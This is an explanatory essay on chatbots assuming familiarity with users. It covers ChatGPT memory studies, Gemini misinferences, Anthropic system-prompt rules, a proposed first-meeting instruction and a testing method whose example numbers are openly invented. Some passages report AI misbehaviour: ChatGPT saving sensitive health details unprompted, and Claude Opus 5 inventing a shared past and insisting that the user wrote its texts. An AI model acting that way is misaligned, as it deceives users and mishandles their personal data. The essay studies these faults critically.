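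OpenAI describes three goals for memory: carrying facts forward, following preferences and staying up to date. For the first goal, it rewards the model for correctly using a relevant fact. It doesn't describe a test of whether the model leaves out an irrelevant fact, or says so when its notes don't contain the answer, so its tests probably wouldn't distinguish a model that does these things from one that doesn't.

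### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined notes that ChatGPT had made about real people. European data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, recruited through the survey site Prolific, requested their chat histories and donated them to the researchers. Each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and 58 were men.

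The histories included a record of each time ChatGPT used its memory tool. The researchers collected these records and traced each one to the user message just before it, which gave them 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people. The entries came from 1,058 conversations, in which about one message in eleven led ChatGPT to save or change a memory.

The best-known result is that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries unprompted. The researchers calculated this by searching the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", which they found in only 84 cases. This method misses requests worded differently, such as "from now on, call me Sam". The search terms given in the paper are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of unprompted entries may be somewhat lower, but only a large number of missed requests would lower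 it much.

OpenAI's rules allowed ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked, so most of these entries were within the rules. But OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unprompted. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the entries and found that 7% contained data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often health. About 35% of participants had at least one entry about their health. These labels are less reliable than the others in the study, because human annotators agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on personal data.

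GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the entries, though much of it was less intimate than the term suggests. The label covered seven kinds of mental state, and 73% of these entries recorded a "desire", which included any preference or goal. Emotions appeared in 14% of them, or about 7% of all entries. Some entries were very personal, such as a note that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

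For assumed familiarity, the important question is whether the notes were true to what people had said. The researchers report that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in the user's words. But this figure measures overlap in wording, which can be high even when the meaning has changed. It also counts ChatGPT's earlier notes as support, so a guess in one note could help support a later one. When the researchers compared each note only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%, though some of the missing words would have come from earlier in the chat.

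A second check used GPT-4o to judge meaning. It rated 77% of the entries as stated in or paraphrased from the user's history, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Some of the last group may have been correct, because GPT-4o didn't have access to files that users had uploaded.

In one weakly supported entry, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" after a user wrote, "Give me bands like Nirvana." The guess is probably true, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else. The note leaves out the request behind the guess, so a model that reads it months later can write "since you like Nirvana" with apparent support. The guess can then affect every later session instead of only the one in which it was made.

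Dash and colleagues also tried to reduce what ChatGPT could store by rewording the user's questions. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a small test of 36 questions, nearly all the reworded questions revealed less about the user, and the answers remained similar. This supports the earlier point that many questions can be answered well without knowing who is asking.

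The study examined the entries ChatGPT saved, not how it used them, so the 4% and 5% figures don't measure how often its replies made false claims. An entry may never affect a reply, or it may affect many without being mentioned, as stored profiles did when they made several models more agreeable. OpenAI has replaced the system that produced these entries with one that draws on more of the user's history, and nobody has published a comparable study of the new system.

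### Real facts and wrong conclusions

Connected apps give an assistant far more material to misread. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warns that Gemini might see hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and assume that they love golf, when they actually go because of their son. Venkatachary gives similar examples. Gemini might suggest nearby concerts because of a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user bought for a brother, or suggest the next book in a series because of a purchase record for a book that the user returned the next day.

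In each example, the record is genuine but doesn't support the conclusion. A photo and a receipt can show that someone was at a golf course and paid, but not that they enjoy golf. A human acquaintance with the same evidence could make the same mistake, but would usually have other evidence too, such as the user's complaints about golf.

Gemini can also give a true fact too much weight, which Google calls "tunnel vision". Venkatachary imagines a coffee lover who asks for an itinerary for Australia and gets one built around coffee shops. A marathon runner who asks what socks to buy might hear only about running socks. In both examples, the assistant has evidence for the fact about the user but not for its relevance to the request. GPT-5.2 did the same when it brought up Carrigan's old book project.

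Google presents these as examples of known problems, not as incidents from named users, and gives no figures for how often they occur. It also says that corrections don't always last. For example, a user might tell Gemini that they don't usually eat steak and get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

In July 2026, people discovered a fault in Claude Opus 5. An unfinished prompt such as "see the below —" could make it write strange texts, as if it were continuing a document. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) describes several hundred of these replies. Nicholls studies how chatbots can reinforce delusions, and Claude had saved memories of that work.

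Claude first told Nicholls, sensibly, that no file or text had arrived. When Nicholls tried the same prompt again, Claude wrote a short biography of Nicholls's late father. The details were true, but Nicholls remembered telling Claude only the father's name and profession. Later replies mixed real details with invented ones. One reply was a rejection letter from a psychiatry journal for a study Nicholls had never carried out.

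Some replies invented a shared history. In one, Claude said it had already told Nicholls's brother Tom something about their joint paper. In another, it said it had left "little breadcrumbs across the sessions" for Nicholls to find. When Nicholls asked about any of these texts, Claude insisted that Nicholls had written them. The notes contained real names and projects, which made the false events more convincing.

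The fault also occurred in temporary chats and when developers used the model directly, and many people couldn't produce it with memory turned on, so memory didn't cause it. Nicholls calls the investigation exploratory, and the essay quotes the most interesting replies from one person's account. The essay is good evidence that a model with little else to go on can build a story from stored notes, but it provides very little evidence of how often this happens when someone asks an ordinary question, such as how long a sourdough starter keeps.

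### How people react when a chatbot mentions the past

People may not expect a chatbot to remember them. Lorrie Cranor, who directs a security and privacy institute at Carnegie Mellon University, compares some users with travellers who tell a stranger on a plane things they would never tell someone they expected to meet again. Cranor told Yildirim (2026), for *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You*, that the chatbot is recording the conversation, which the stranger is unlikely to be doing.

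Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, tested how people respond to accurate reminders. They had 169 people, with an average age of about 23, talk to a scripted chatbot about flossing their teeth once a week for three weeks. The researchers assigned each person to one of three versions:

- The first referred to the previous week only in general terms.
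- The second quoted the person, as in "Last week you said 'My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss'".
- The third paraphrased them, as in "Last week you said that your teeth hurt".

After the third session, people rated both specific versions as more engaged and more intelligent than the general one, but they were no keener to continue using them. The quoting version also made people more concerned that the chatbot was collecting too much information about them.

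The privacy result is weaker than the others. The researchers asked six privacy questions, and only this one showed a statistically significant difference, which could easily happen by chance with that many comparisons. Average concern was also low in all three groups, perhaps because many people don't consider flossing very private.

Interviews with 15 of the participants help explain the ratings. One person who had received paraphrases said it was like a friend remembering something from their last meeting. Another, whose chatbot had quoted them, found this "a little unnerving" because they hadn't expected it to remember. When the researchers showed the interviewees all three versions, ten preferred paraphrases and five preferred quotations. All 15 ranked the general version last.

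Users who preferred quotations often saw the chatbot as a tool and trusted their own words more than its summary. A quotation also makes an error easier to spot. "User likes Nirvana" sounds plausible, but "you asked for bands like Nirvana" would show the user what they had said.

The general version had a related problem. One participant said that when the chatbot tried to pick up the previous conversation, they had no idea what they had written in it. A phrase such as "as we discussed" puts users in much the same position, because it doesn't remind them of anything in particular and gives them little to check if it is false.

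People liked a chatbot that correctly recalled their sore teeth, but Cox and colleagues didn't test how people would react to one that made up such a detail. The study also used a simple scripted chatbot in 2023, and people who now expect assistants to have memory may find accurate recall less surprising.

### How people react when a chatbot forgets

Chatbots can also hurt users by forgetting. For the Leiden University master's thesis *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, Danisan (2026) interviewed 12 frequent users in the summer of 2025. Eight mainly used ChatGPT and four used Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters.

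Ten of the 12 said they felt annoyed or frustrated when a chatbot forgot something. Six reacted more strongly when the forgotten information was personal, using words such as "hurt" and "disappointed". One compared it to a sister forgetting their birthday. Others hardly minded, including one who said the disappointment lasted "maybe a millisecond" because the chatbot was just a robot.

People usually tried to repair the conversation by repeating the missing facts, starting a new chat with a summary or steering towards another subject. One person kept insisting on their own version of events until the chatbot went along with it. This gets the person and the chatbot back to the same account, but the tests with loaded questions suggest it would work just as well if that account were false.

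The chatbot's forgetting also changed what some people were willing to share. Three said they became less open or gave fewer details, while two said they remained as open or became more so. One participant had expected the chatbot to remember past conversations as a person would, and wished they had known from the start how limited its memory was.

The thesis can't show how common any of these reactions are. Danisan recruited people who had used a chatbot for personal conversations and had a memorable experience of it forgetting something, so frustration was likely to come up. Participants came from Reddit groups and Danisan's own contacts, and most used free versions, which may forget more. People who had given up on chatbots after a bad experience were less likely to take part.

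Danisan also relied on what people remembered and didn't examine the conversations, so the most relevant story is hard to interpret. One participant had told ChatGPT that they were introverted and wanted advice on approaching people. It replied with a suggestion for someone who likes "to go out a lot". The participant reacted with "wait, that's not who I am" and called the experience a reality check about how much the chatbot knew.

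Danisan classes this as forgetting, but the chatbot also claimed to know something about the user that the user had never said. The original remark may have dropped out of the context, or a stored note may have been wrong. The remark may also have still been in the context, and the model wrote a stock phrase anyway. A better memory would fix the first problem, but not necessarily the other two.

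## What system prompts say about knowing the user

Better memory would not stop a chatbot from writing "as we discussed" out of habit. Developers can also tell the model, usually in the system prompt, how to treat people it knows nothing about. The system prompts Anthropic published for four of its models in 2026 contain several rules about what Claude may assume. They have no single instruction for meeting a user for the first time, and some rules encourage Claude to guess.

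### Which prompts are public

The programmer Simon Willison, who compares successive versions of Anthropic's system prompts, describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026). The published prompts go back to July 2024. They are in English, though Anthropic translates the headings of some of the pages.

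Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and published a prompt for it the same day. The prompt is 31,881 characters long, according to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On 9 November Anthropic also updated the prompts of two older models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, adding rules that the September prompt for Fable 5.1 lacks.

Anthropic publishes only part of what Claude reads. Its *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions it doesn't publish. The prompts don't apply to products that developers build on Claude, so a shop's chatbot has only the instructions the shop wrote.

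Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a sign that parts of the prompt are unpublished. Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending an abusive conversation, although its published prompt no longer mentioned them. When Willison asked where the rules came from, Claude replied that other blocks follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on, including notes on memory and on searching past chats. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, since models also invent explanations for what they write. But this account is consistent with Anthropic's notice, and it suggests that the instructions most relevant to a shared past are not public.

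### Rules against assuming things

The four prompts differ, sometimes for no obvious reason.

| Rule in the published prompt | Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Fable 5.1 (September) | Opus 4.8 (November) | Opus 5 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid claims about the user's mental state or motives | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Check whether a file or image the user implies is really there | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
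| Use no pet names unless the user asks | No | No | Yes | No |
| Treat the user as a capable adult unless they seem to be a minor | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Try to address an ambiguous query before asking about it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| For a child's medicine, ask for age and weight if the user gives neither | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The first and broadest of these rules, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), is that Claude should avoid claims about "any individual's mental state, conditions, or motivation, including the user's", and should avoid speculating about motives unless someone specifically asks. Anthropic's reason is that Claude relies on the user's account of a situation and can't verify it. This reason applies better to absent people than to the user, whom Claude can ask. If a user complains about a sister who never replies to messages, for example, Claude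 has heard only one side and can't ask the sister for hers.

Fable 5.1 also must not name a diagnosis that the person hasn't disclosed. Suppose someone writes that they have let their starter die and can't face getting up in the morning. Claude may describe what they are going through and suggest a doctor, but it must not call this depression unless they use the word first.

A related rule applies when someone shows signs of disordered eating. Claude should not link their eating to a relationship, trauma or circumstance they never mentioned, which Anthropic calls "speculation presented as insight". Claude can reflect what the person did say and ask what connections they see. The rule covers only disordered eating, though the method would work just as well with someone who keeps abandoning projects halfway.

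Another Fable 5.1 rule forbids using a name the person hasn't given, including one worked out from an email address or username, because a name is "a claim about who someone is". Someone with the username "ryeguy_dan" is probably called Dan, but could be Dan's daughter. OpenAI, by contrast, lets ChatGPT use the name on the account.

All four prompts warn Claude that a message may imply a file or image is present when it isn't, since the user may have forgotten to upload it. As with the flour question in the section on false history, Claude should check what the user has presupposed before going along with it. None of the four prompts addresses a missing conversation as directly.

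In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the rules on voting come closest to the support test. The user's party, ideology or any other personal characteristic "is context, not the answer", and Claude must not assume a vote from it. Claude can organize the options around views and priorities the user has shared. If the user hasn't shared any, it gives a short neutral summary and then asks what matters most to them. The rules therefore count what a person has said about an issue as support, but not their membership of a group. Fu and colleagues found that some models give more weight to the group. The rules cover only voting, so a retired farmer's question about rent control would fall outside them unless an election came up.

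These rules cover little of the sourdough reply from the first section. Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 have a rule against claims about the user's mental state, such as "I can tell how much this starter means to you", and motives, such as "since you're really working towards selling your bread". The reply also invents an earlier conversation and assumes that the user likes short answers and has agreed on a purpose, but no published rule specifically forbids these. Fable 5.1 has a general rule to admit when it has no real basis for a fact. That might cover "as we discussed", but the rule appears in a passage about out-of-date knowledge, so a model could easily read it as applying only to news.

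All four prompts tell Claude not to make negative assumptions about people's abilities, and none has a matching rule about flattering ones. Skipping the explanation of hydration might even seem polite, but a beginner whom Claude mistakes for an expert gets an answer they can't use and may be too embarrassed to say so.

### Rules that invite a guess

Some rules instead favor answering without first asking for more information, and the clearest are in the April prompt for Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), a person who leaves out minor details usually wants "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask first only when it can't answer without the missing information, as when a request refers to an attachment that isn't there.

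This is sensible for most requests. Someone who asks for a bread recipe without saying how many people it must feed would rather get a recipe for one loaf than a question. But calling a detail "minor" is a judgement about the user. Most people would consider the type of flour minor, but it is serious for someone with coeliac disease.

The later prompts still contain a shorter version of the rule, in which Claude tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. Claude can do this without choosing one reading of the query. It could answer "How do I fix a flat loaf?" by explaining what to do with the flat loaf and how to get a better rise next time. But the same prompts also call for brief replies with few caveats. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they make it easiest for a model to pick one reading without saying so.

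A newer line may make this worse. In the November prompts for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Claude generally doesn't quote or paraphrase the user's message, because doing so can seem rude. A few words of paraphrase are the easiest way to reveal a misreading, though repeating the question at the start of every reply is tiresome. The phrase "for the loaf you've already baked" would show the user which problem Claude had chosen, and the word "generally" leaves room for it.

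Both November prompts make an exception to Anthropic's preference for answering first when a medicine is for a child. If the user says so but gives neither age nor weight, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026) has Claude ask for both, because a small error in the dose can seriously harm an infant. The trade-off is the same as in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping test, but a wrong guess can do much more harm.

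Under the Opus 4.7 system prompt, if a tool could supply a missing detail, such as the user's calendar or location, Claude should also use it before asking. A fact found this way has evidence behind it, but the user may not know that Claude looked it up. Suppose someone asks when to start the dough for Saturday, and Claude sees a lunch in their calendar. If Claude answers only "Start on Friday evening" and the lunch has moved, the user has no reason to mention it. Claude can make the error easier to catch by saying "Start on Friday evening, since your calendar has lunch at noon."

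The prompts require Claude to make some inferences about the user. It must keep the conversation suitable for young people if it suspects it is talking with a minor, and watch for signs of a mental health crisis. Fable 5.1 must also avoid making claims about the user's state of mind, even though it has to form a view of it. These rules are compatible, because Claude can share a concern and suggest someone to talk to without diagnosing anything. Acting on a guess is also easier to defend in these cases than in most conversations, because treating a child as an adult could put the child at risk, while an adult mistaken for a teenager only gets slightly less candid answers.

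### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI sets out similar rules in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI uses the document to guide training, so the rules are meant to apply in any product that runs on the models, whereas Anthropic's chat prompts apply only in Anthropic's own apps. A model may follow a rule from training less exactly than one in its context, but developers don't have to remember to include the trained rule in their prompts.

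In the versions published in 2025, OpenAI asks the model to look beyond the literal wording of a request and consider what the person probably wants, including details they left out. It also warns the model not to stray too far from the wording or make unfounded assumptions about those details. When a request is unclear, the model can state its assumptions, ask a question, or do both, depending on how serious a mistake would be. The warning is broader than anything in the four Claude prompts because it covers any unfounded assumption, not just those about moods, names or votes. It is also vaguer, so a model that treats "since you're selling your bread" as a fair inference from a question about consistency would not apply the warning to it.

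The Model Spec also asks for an objective point of view by default. On disputed subjects, the model should describe the main positions fairly and give the same facts however the user phrases the question. If a model followed this perfectly, a wrong guess about someone's politics could change its tone or examples but not the facts.

Written principles don't guarantee that a model will follow them, though. GPT-5 was one of the six models whose survey answers changed when Törnberg and Schimmel described the person asking as a conservative Republican. Survey answers are mostly opinions, so this doesn't directly break the rule about facts, but a default of objectivity should still reduce this kind of adjustment to the audience.

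### What a rule is evidence of

Such rules may correct things that models did wrong, but they can also serve other purposes. Willison suggested in 2025 that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do before it was told not to. Changing a prompt takes far less work than retraining a model, so the prompt is a natural place to correct unwanted behavior. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) notes that changes to prompts over time also reveal product design decisions, among other things.

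Some rules in the system prompts seem to be responses to things Claude had already done. Fable 5.1 must avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and Willison notes that people had often complained about Claude overusing them. It would be odd to ban such specific words otherwise. The rule about inferring names from email addresses is similarly specific, so Claude had probably done this at least a few times.

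Other lines have a different origin, such as the long new passage in the September prompt against reproducing song lyrics. It appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. A company facing a lawsuit has reason to write such a rule even if its model rarely reproduces lyrics. Similarly, a rule against guessing the user's mental state could follow from thousands of complaints, one alarming conversation, or a hypothetical one raised in a meeting.

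A rule in a system prompt shows that the developer was concerned about a behavior, but not how often it happened. A missing rule shows even less. The Opus 5 prompt has no line about the user's mental state or motives, although the Opus 4.8 prompt, updated the same day, has one. The line may have been unnecessary for Opus 5, or Anthropic may cover the subject in training or in an unpublished part of the prompt.

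Removed rules are also hard to interpret. Willison has a language model summarize each change, and its summary for Fable 5.1 lists several removed rules against encouraging users to depend on Claude. One barred Claude from thanking people merely for reaching out, and another from repeatedly saying it was willing to talk. The new model may no longer have these habits, or Anthropic may have decided that the rules did more harm than good, and only tests of the models' replies could show which.

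### The dispute over Claude's memory instructions

The instructions that deal most directly with overfamiliarity came with Claude's memory feature in autumn 2025. They are not in Anthropic's published prompts, and the public knows them only from unofficial copies, so nobody outside the company can check the exact wording. Anthropic has since changed how the feature saves its notes, so the instructions may have changed too.

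According to those copies, Anthropic told Claude two things that are hard to combine. One was a warning that stored memories can make a relationship seem closer than it is. When a person remembers your plans, it suggests closeness because people can keep track of only a few others, whereas software can store notes on millions of users and insert them as needed. Claude should therefore not become overfamiliar just because its context contains a few scraps of text about someone.

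The other instruction, about style, was to use relevant memories as if Claude simply knew them, without mentioning the memory system or a fact's source unless the user asked. Claude was also to avoid phrases that sound like someone consulting a file.

Critics can object that the second instruction works against the first. Friends recall things about each other without announcing it, so a chatbot that does the same will seem more like a friend, whatever else its prompt contains. Unannounced recall also hides the source of a claim, which the user needs to know to check it. Suppose the notes contain "User likes Nirvana" because the user once asked for similar bands. If Claude writes "you could put some Nirvana on while the dough rises", the user can't tell whether Claude is relying on something they said, a guess in its notes or the band's popularity. Until that is clear, the user's taste for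 Nirvana isn't common ground between them.

There is a reasonable case for the wording. Few people want a reply that begins "According to my stored notes, you bake rye bread", especially if every reply does. The copies also include instructions for Claude to use memories selectively, and not at all for general questions, which should keep such details out of most conversations. A product can also list its sources outside the reply or let users check the notes.

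In the study of the flossing chatbot, people liked specific reminders, but both kinds began with "Last week you said", which names the source. Cox and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that used the fact without mentioning last week, so their results give no reason to think people would prefer natural recall.

The objection seems right for some memories and too strong for others. When Claude recommends a part for "your Canon", the user can immediately see what Claude believes and correct it, so adding the date of the conversation doesn't help. A short attribution is useful when the note is old, sensitive or partly a guess, or when it changes the advice without appearing in it. For example, "You mentioned in March that you were avoiding gluten, so I've left out the barley" is only a few words longer and lets the user reply that the diet ended in April.

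Under a later instruction, also known only from unofficial copies, Claude should search earlier chats when a user's message seems to depend on one, because people write as if Claude shares their history. The published prompt for Opus 4.7 has a similar rule. Claude must check whether it has a tool that could reach memory or past conversations before saying it has no access to them. Otherwise "I can't see our earlier chats" may be untrue, even though Claude isn't inventing anything.

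### A first-meeting instruction, line by line

A developer could combine the useful parts of these texts into a short instruction, like the one below for a general assistant. A developer whose product has a fixed purpose, such as handling returns for a shop, should state that purpose first, since it gives the model information about why people come.

> Treat the person as someone you have not met, unless this conversation or the notes supplied with it show otherwise.

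The line tells the model how to behave without stating that it has never met the user, which an empty context can't establish. The second half keeps the instruction from overriding a memory feature. Someone who has saved a gluten allergy should not have to mention it again just because the developer wanted to prevent false familiarity.

> You do not know their skill, their views, their tastes, their plans or their reason for asking until they tell you or their words make it clear.

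Naming the five subjects makes clear where the model should be careful. No model can follow a shorter instruction like "make no assumptions", because every answer assumes at least a language and a level of detail. The five subjects correspond roughly to Horrocks's categories, plus the purpose of the conversation, and most of them are missing from Anthropic's published rules. Moods and diagnoses could be added if the product often deals with personal problems.

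> Use what they have told you, and draw the ordinary conclusions from it. If they use technical terms correctly, answer at that level. Do not infer their views or background from a name, a job, a hobby or the way they write.

The first two sentences allow the model to draw conclusions that nearly anyone would draw from the message. Without that permission, a cautious model might ask a professional baker whether they have an oven. The third sentence rules out conclusions based on group membership, much like Opus 5's voting rule, but it covers every subject. A user's job needs some care, because a model told that the user is a nurse has good reason to use medical terms but no reason to guess how they vote.

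> If one answer suits nearly everyone, give it. If the answer depends on something you do not know, cover the likely cases briefly or answer and then ask one question. Ask first only when you cannot answer without the detail, or when a wrong guess could do serious harm.

This keeps Anthropic's preference for answering first and adds the exception that Anthropic makes for children's doses. The instruction should say when to ask, because a general instruction to ask more made GPT-3.5 ask far too often in the 2023 experiment. The fridge question needs no follow-up, but "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" does, because an answer that assumes the most likely mushroom could be fatal.

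> When you guess, word it so that the person can reject it. Write "if you are baking to sell", not "since you are baking to sell".

Replacing "since" with "if" avoids assuming that the user has the plan, so someone who bakes only for the family can skip the sentence. The change is a single word, so it still fits when the user wants short replies, while a separate list of assumptions might not. The example matters more than the rule because a model told only to let users reject its guesses could still write "since", which presents a guess as fact.

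The line can't reveal a guess that affects only what the model leaves out. The earlier ban on inferring background is meant to prevent such guesses, but a similar instruction didn't stop the shifts that Fu and colleagues measured, so a developer should not rely on it completely.

> Do not treat your earlier guesses as things the person told you. If they correct you, drop the guess and anything you based on it.

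The first sentence is meant to keep a chatbot that guesses the user sells bread from producing a costing sheet three messages later. The second is included because a corrected chatbot often drops the stated assumption but keeps what followed from it. For example, a user who writes "I'm not selling anything" probably doesn't want the standard loaf weight either.

> If they mention an earlier conversation, look for it if you have a way to. If you cannot find it, say that you cannot see it. Do not say that it never happened, and do not guess what was in it. Help with whatever does not depend on it.

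The order follows the rule in Opus 4.7 that Claude should check its tools before saying it lacks access to something. A search can fail even if the conversation took place, because the user may have deleted it, used another account or talked to a different chatbot. The last sentence prevents an interruption when the answer doesn't depend on the earlier chat.

A product that handles dangerous subjects also needs its system prompt to say that a user's claim of past help doesn't authorize more. In the rules on weapons for Opus 4.8, Anthropic warns that "past assistance is not authorization", even when a summary of an earlier session shows Claude already helping. A user's own account of such a session is weaker evidence than a summary, so it shouldn't authorize anything either. A developer can leave this out of a chatbot about bread, where it hardly matters.

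> Follow these lines without mentioning them, and do not announce that you are meeting the person for the first time.

A model that has just read several sentences about strangers may start its replies with "As we haven't met, I don't know how experienced you are", which is accurate but quickly becomes irritating. The system prompt's line forbids only unprompted announcements about a first meeting, so the model can still admit that it can't see an earlier conversation when the user asks about one. Opus 4.8 has a comparable rule against citing its system prompt to explain its behaviour, because users can't see the prompt and find such remarks confusing.

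## How to test whether a first-meeting instruction works

No published study appears to have tested a first-meeting instruction directly. The nearest experiment concerns a chatbot that invents a past for itself. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) gave a model messages in which a user described a personal experience and invited it to respond in kind. The model made up experiences, such as a childhood, a pet or a recent breakup, in about 39% of its turns. When Chen added one instruction saying that the model had no past, the rate fell to 1%. An unrelated placebo instruction didn't have this effect.

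This is encouraging, since "as we discussed" also refers to an invented past. But "you have no past" is true in every conversation, so a model can follow it without checking anything. A first-meeting instruction is harder to follow because the model has to compare each claim about the user with what the user has written. A test should therefore check for over-correction as well as assumed familiarity.

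### Several judges, the same transcripts

A person or a model has to judge which replies assume too much. Horrocks's small, self-published trials of the Sampo Diagnostic Kit show how much the result can depend on the judge. The kit includes five artificial transcripts with a known number of planted assumptions, and Gemini and ChatGPT each counted the ones they found.

| Transcript | Planted | Gemini's count | ChatGPT's count |
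|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Mostly projected intent | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Mixed with fair inferences | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Light | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Clean | 0 | 2 (borderline) | 0 |

The two judges roughly agreed on the heavy and clean transcripts. The result for the light transcript is more worrying, because both judges found the two planted assumptions and reported two more, which doubled the total. A successful first-meeting instruction should produce transcripts like this one. The judges may have been too strict, or the transcript may contain two assumptions that nobody meant to plant. Independent human labels would help settle this, but Horrocks doesn't report any.

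Both judges counted seven assumptions in the mixed transcript, but Gemini gave it the kit's worst rating and ChatGPT gave it the middle one. Horrocks notes that Gemini measured the rate per session and ChatGPT measured it per reply. Seven assumptions is a much higher rate over eight sessions than over all the replies in them.

The four models agreed less on a summary of a real Claude history. ChatGPT counted 7 assumptions, Gemini 6, Grok 2 and DeepSeek 0. ChatGPT still called the history "grounded", the best rating, because the assumptions were sparse for the number of turns. The kit allows that rating only for one or two isolated assumptions in a whole history, so ChatGPT in effect applied its own rule. DeepSeek reported 0 because it declined to analyse individual phrases, on the grounds that a summary doesn't preserve them. That may have been the soundest response of the four.

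A model auditing itself may also be lenient about its own replies. In Horrocks's trials, the more obvious problem was that the models audited different material, so the results can't show which chatbot assumes least. Claude searched about 50 of its own conversations and reported at least 14 assumptions, all in three conversations. ChatGPT reported none in 18 records, but those records contained compressed versions of its replies. Copilot had no history to search, so it audited its own system prompt and reported five assumptions.

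Horrocks advises people to try another judge if theirs misses more than half of the planted assumptions. That threshold may be good enough for someone curious about their own chats, but it is too loose for measuring an instruction, because a judge that missed seven of the 15 in the heavy transcript would pass.

### What agreement between judges can hide

Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *CoMPASS*, a much larger study. They had a model play a user who became increasingly attached to a chatbot over up to 12 turns. They ran 800 conversations with eight chatbots, including control conversations without the growing attachment. Two judge models scored each reply from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the attachment).

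The judges' overall scores correlated at 0.80, and their rankings of the eight chatbots were almost identical. But the judges reached different verdicts on ten of the study's 24 planned comparisons with the control conversations, and in seven the effects pointed in opposite directions.

The judges disagreed at the bottom of the scale. One gave 52% of replies a 0, while the other gave only 9% a 0 and usually gave a 1. The second judge's scores for ordinary replies were therefore already higher, which left less room for an increase. A test of a first-meeting instruction also compares two conditions, so a high correlation between judges wouldn't be enough to validate the test.

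The judges agreed least on whether the chatbot helped to build a story about its lasting identity or its history with the user, the item closest to invented shared history. The correlation for individual replies was only 0.46, and Singh and colleagues left this item out of their main scores.

Human labels can be unreliable too. Chen asked people to rate replies on a scale from directing the user towards other people to presenting the chatbot as the user's only support. Agreement was high for replies at the extremes (0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and close to zero for those in the middle. Showing judge models the whole conversation didn't improve their agreement on the middle cases.

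The support test should be easier to apply, because a labeller can check whether the user ever mentioned selling bread. Labellers will probably disagree more about lines such as "I can tell how much this starter means to you", since the user's wording may hint at emotion.

### A test in five steps

A developer could test a first-meeting instruction as follows:

1. Collect 200 varied opening messages. Real first messages from a public log are better than invented ones. Some should be plain questions, some should contain a cue such as "dorm fridge", and some should leave out a detail that matters. None should mention an earlier chat, which needs a separate test.
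2. Give every message to the same model under two system prompts that are identical except for the instruction. A third prompt with an unrelated instruction of similar length would serve as a placebo.
3. Collect three replies to each message under each prompt, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. Count an opening as a failure if at least two of the three replies contain an unsupported assumption.
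4. Have two people apply the support test to a random sample of replies without knowing which prompt produced them. Use a judge model for the rest only if it agrees well with the human labels under each prompt separately.
5. Repeat the comparison with 100 conversations that contain real history, meaning facts the user has stated, either earlier in the session or in a past chat that the product has stored. Each final message should need one of those facts. Count the replies that ignore it or ask for it again.

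The rule in step 3 greatly affects the result. If a model makes an unsupported assumption in 5% of its replies to each message, the chance that at least one of three replies contains one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, while the chance that at least two do is about 0.7%. Both figures are correct, but the developer should choose the rule before seeing the results and also report the rate for single replies.

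Hiding the prompt from the labellers may not always work, because a reply that opens with "As we haven't met" reveals that the prompt contained the instruction. The developer should count such announcements as a separate fault.

The support test can also miss assumptions that the model doesn't state. To catch these, the developer can include pairs of openings that differ in one cue, such as "dorm fridge" and "fridge", as in the experiments on hidden assumptions.

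### The test with invented numbers

All the results in this example are invented. Without the instruction, 30 of the 200 openings fail. With it, 12 fail.

| | Fails with the instruction | Passes with the instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Passes without it | 6 | 164 | 170 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The failure rate falls from 15% to 6%, a drop of 9 percentage points. Both prompts received the same openings, so the uncertainty depends mainly on the openings whose result changed. If b openings improve, c worsen and n is the total, then:

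standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The standard error here is √(30 − 1.62) / 200, or about 2.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 4 to 14 points.

McNemar's test, which Chen used for the no-past instruction, uses only the 30 openings that changed. If the instruction made no difference, each would be as likely to improve as to worsen. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 6, in either direction, would then happen about 0.14% of the time.

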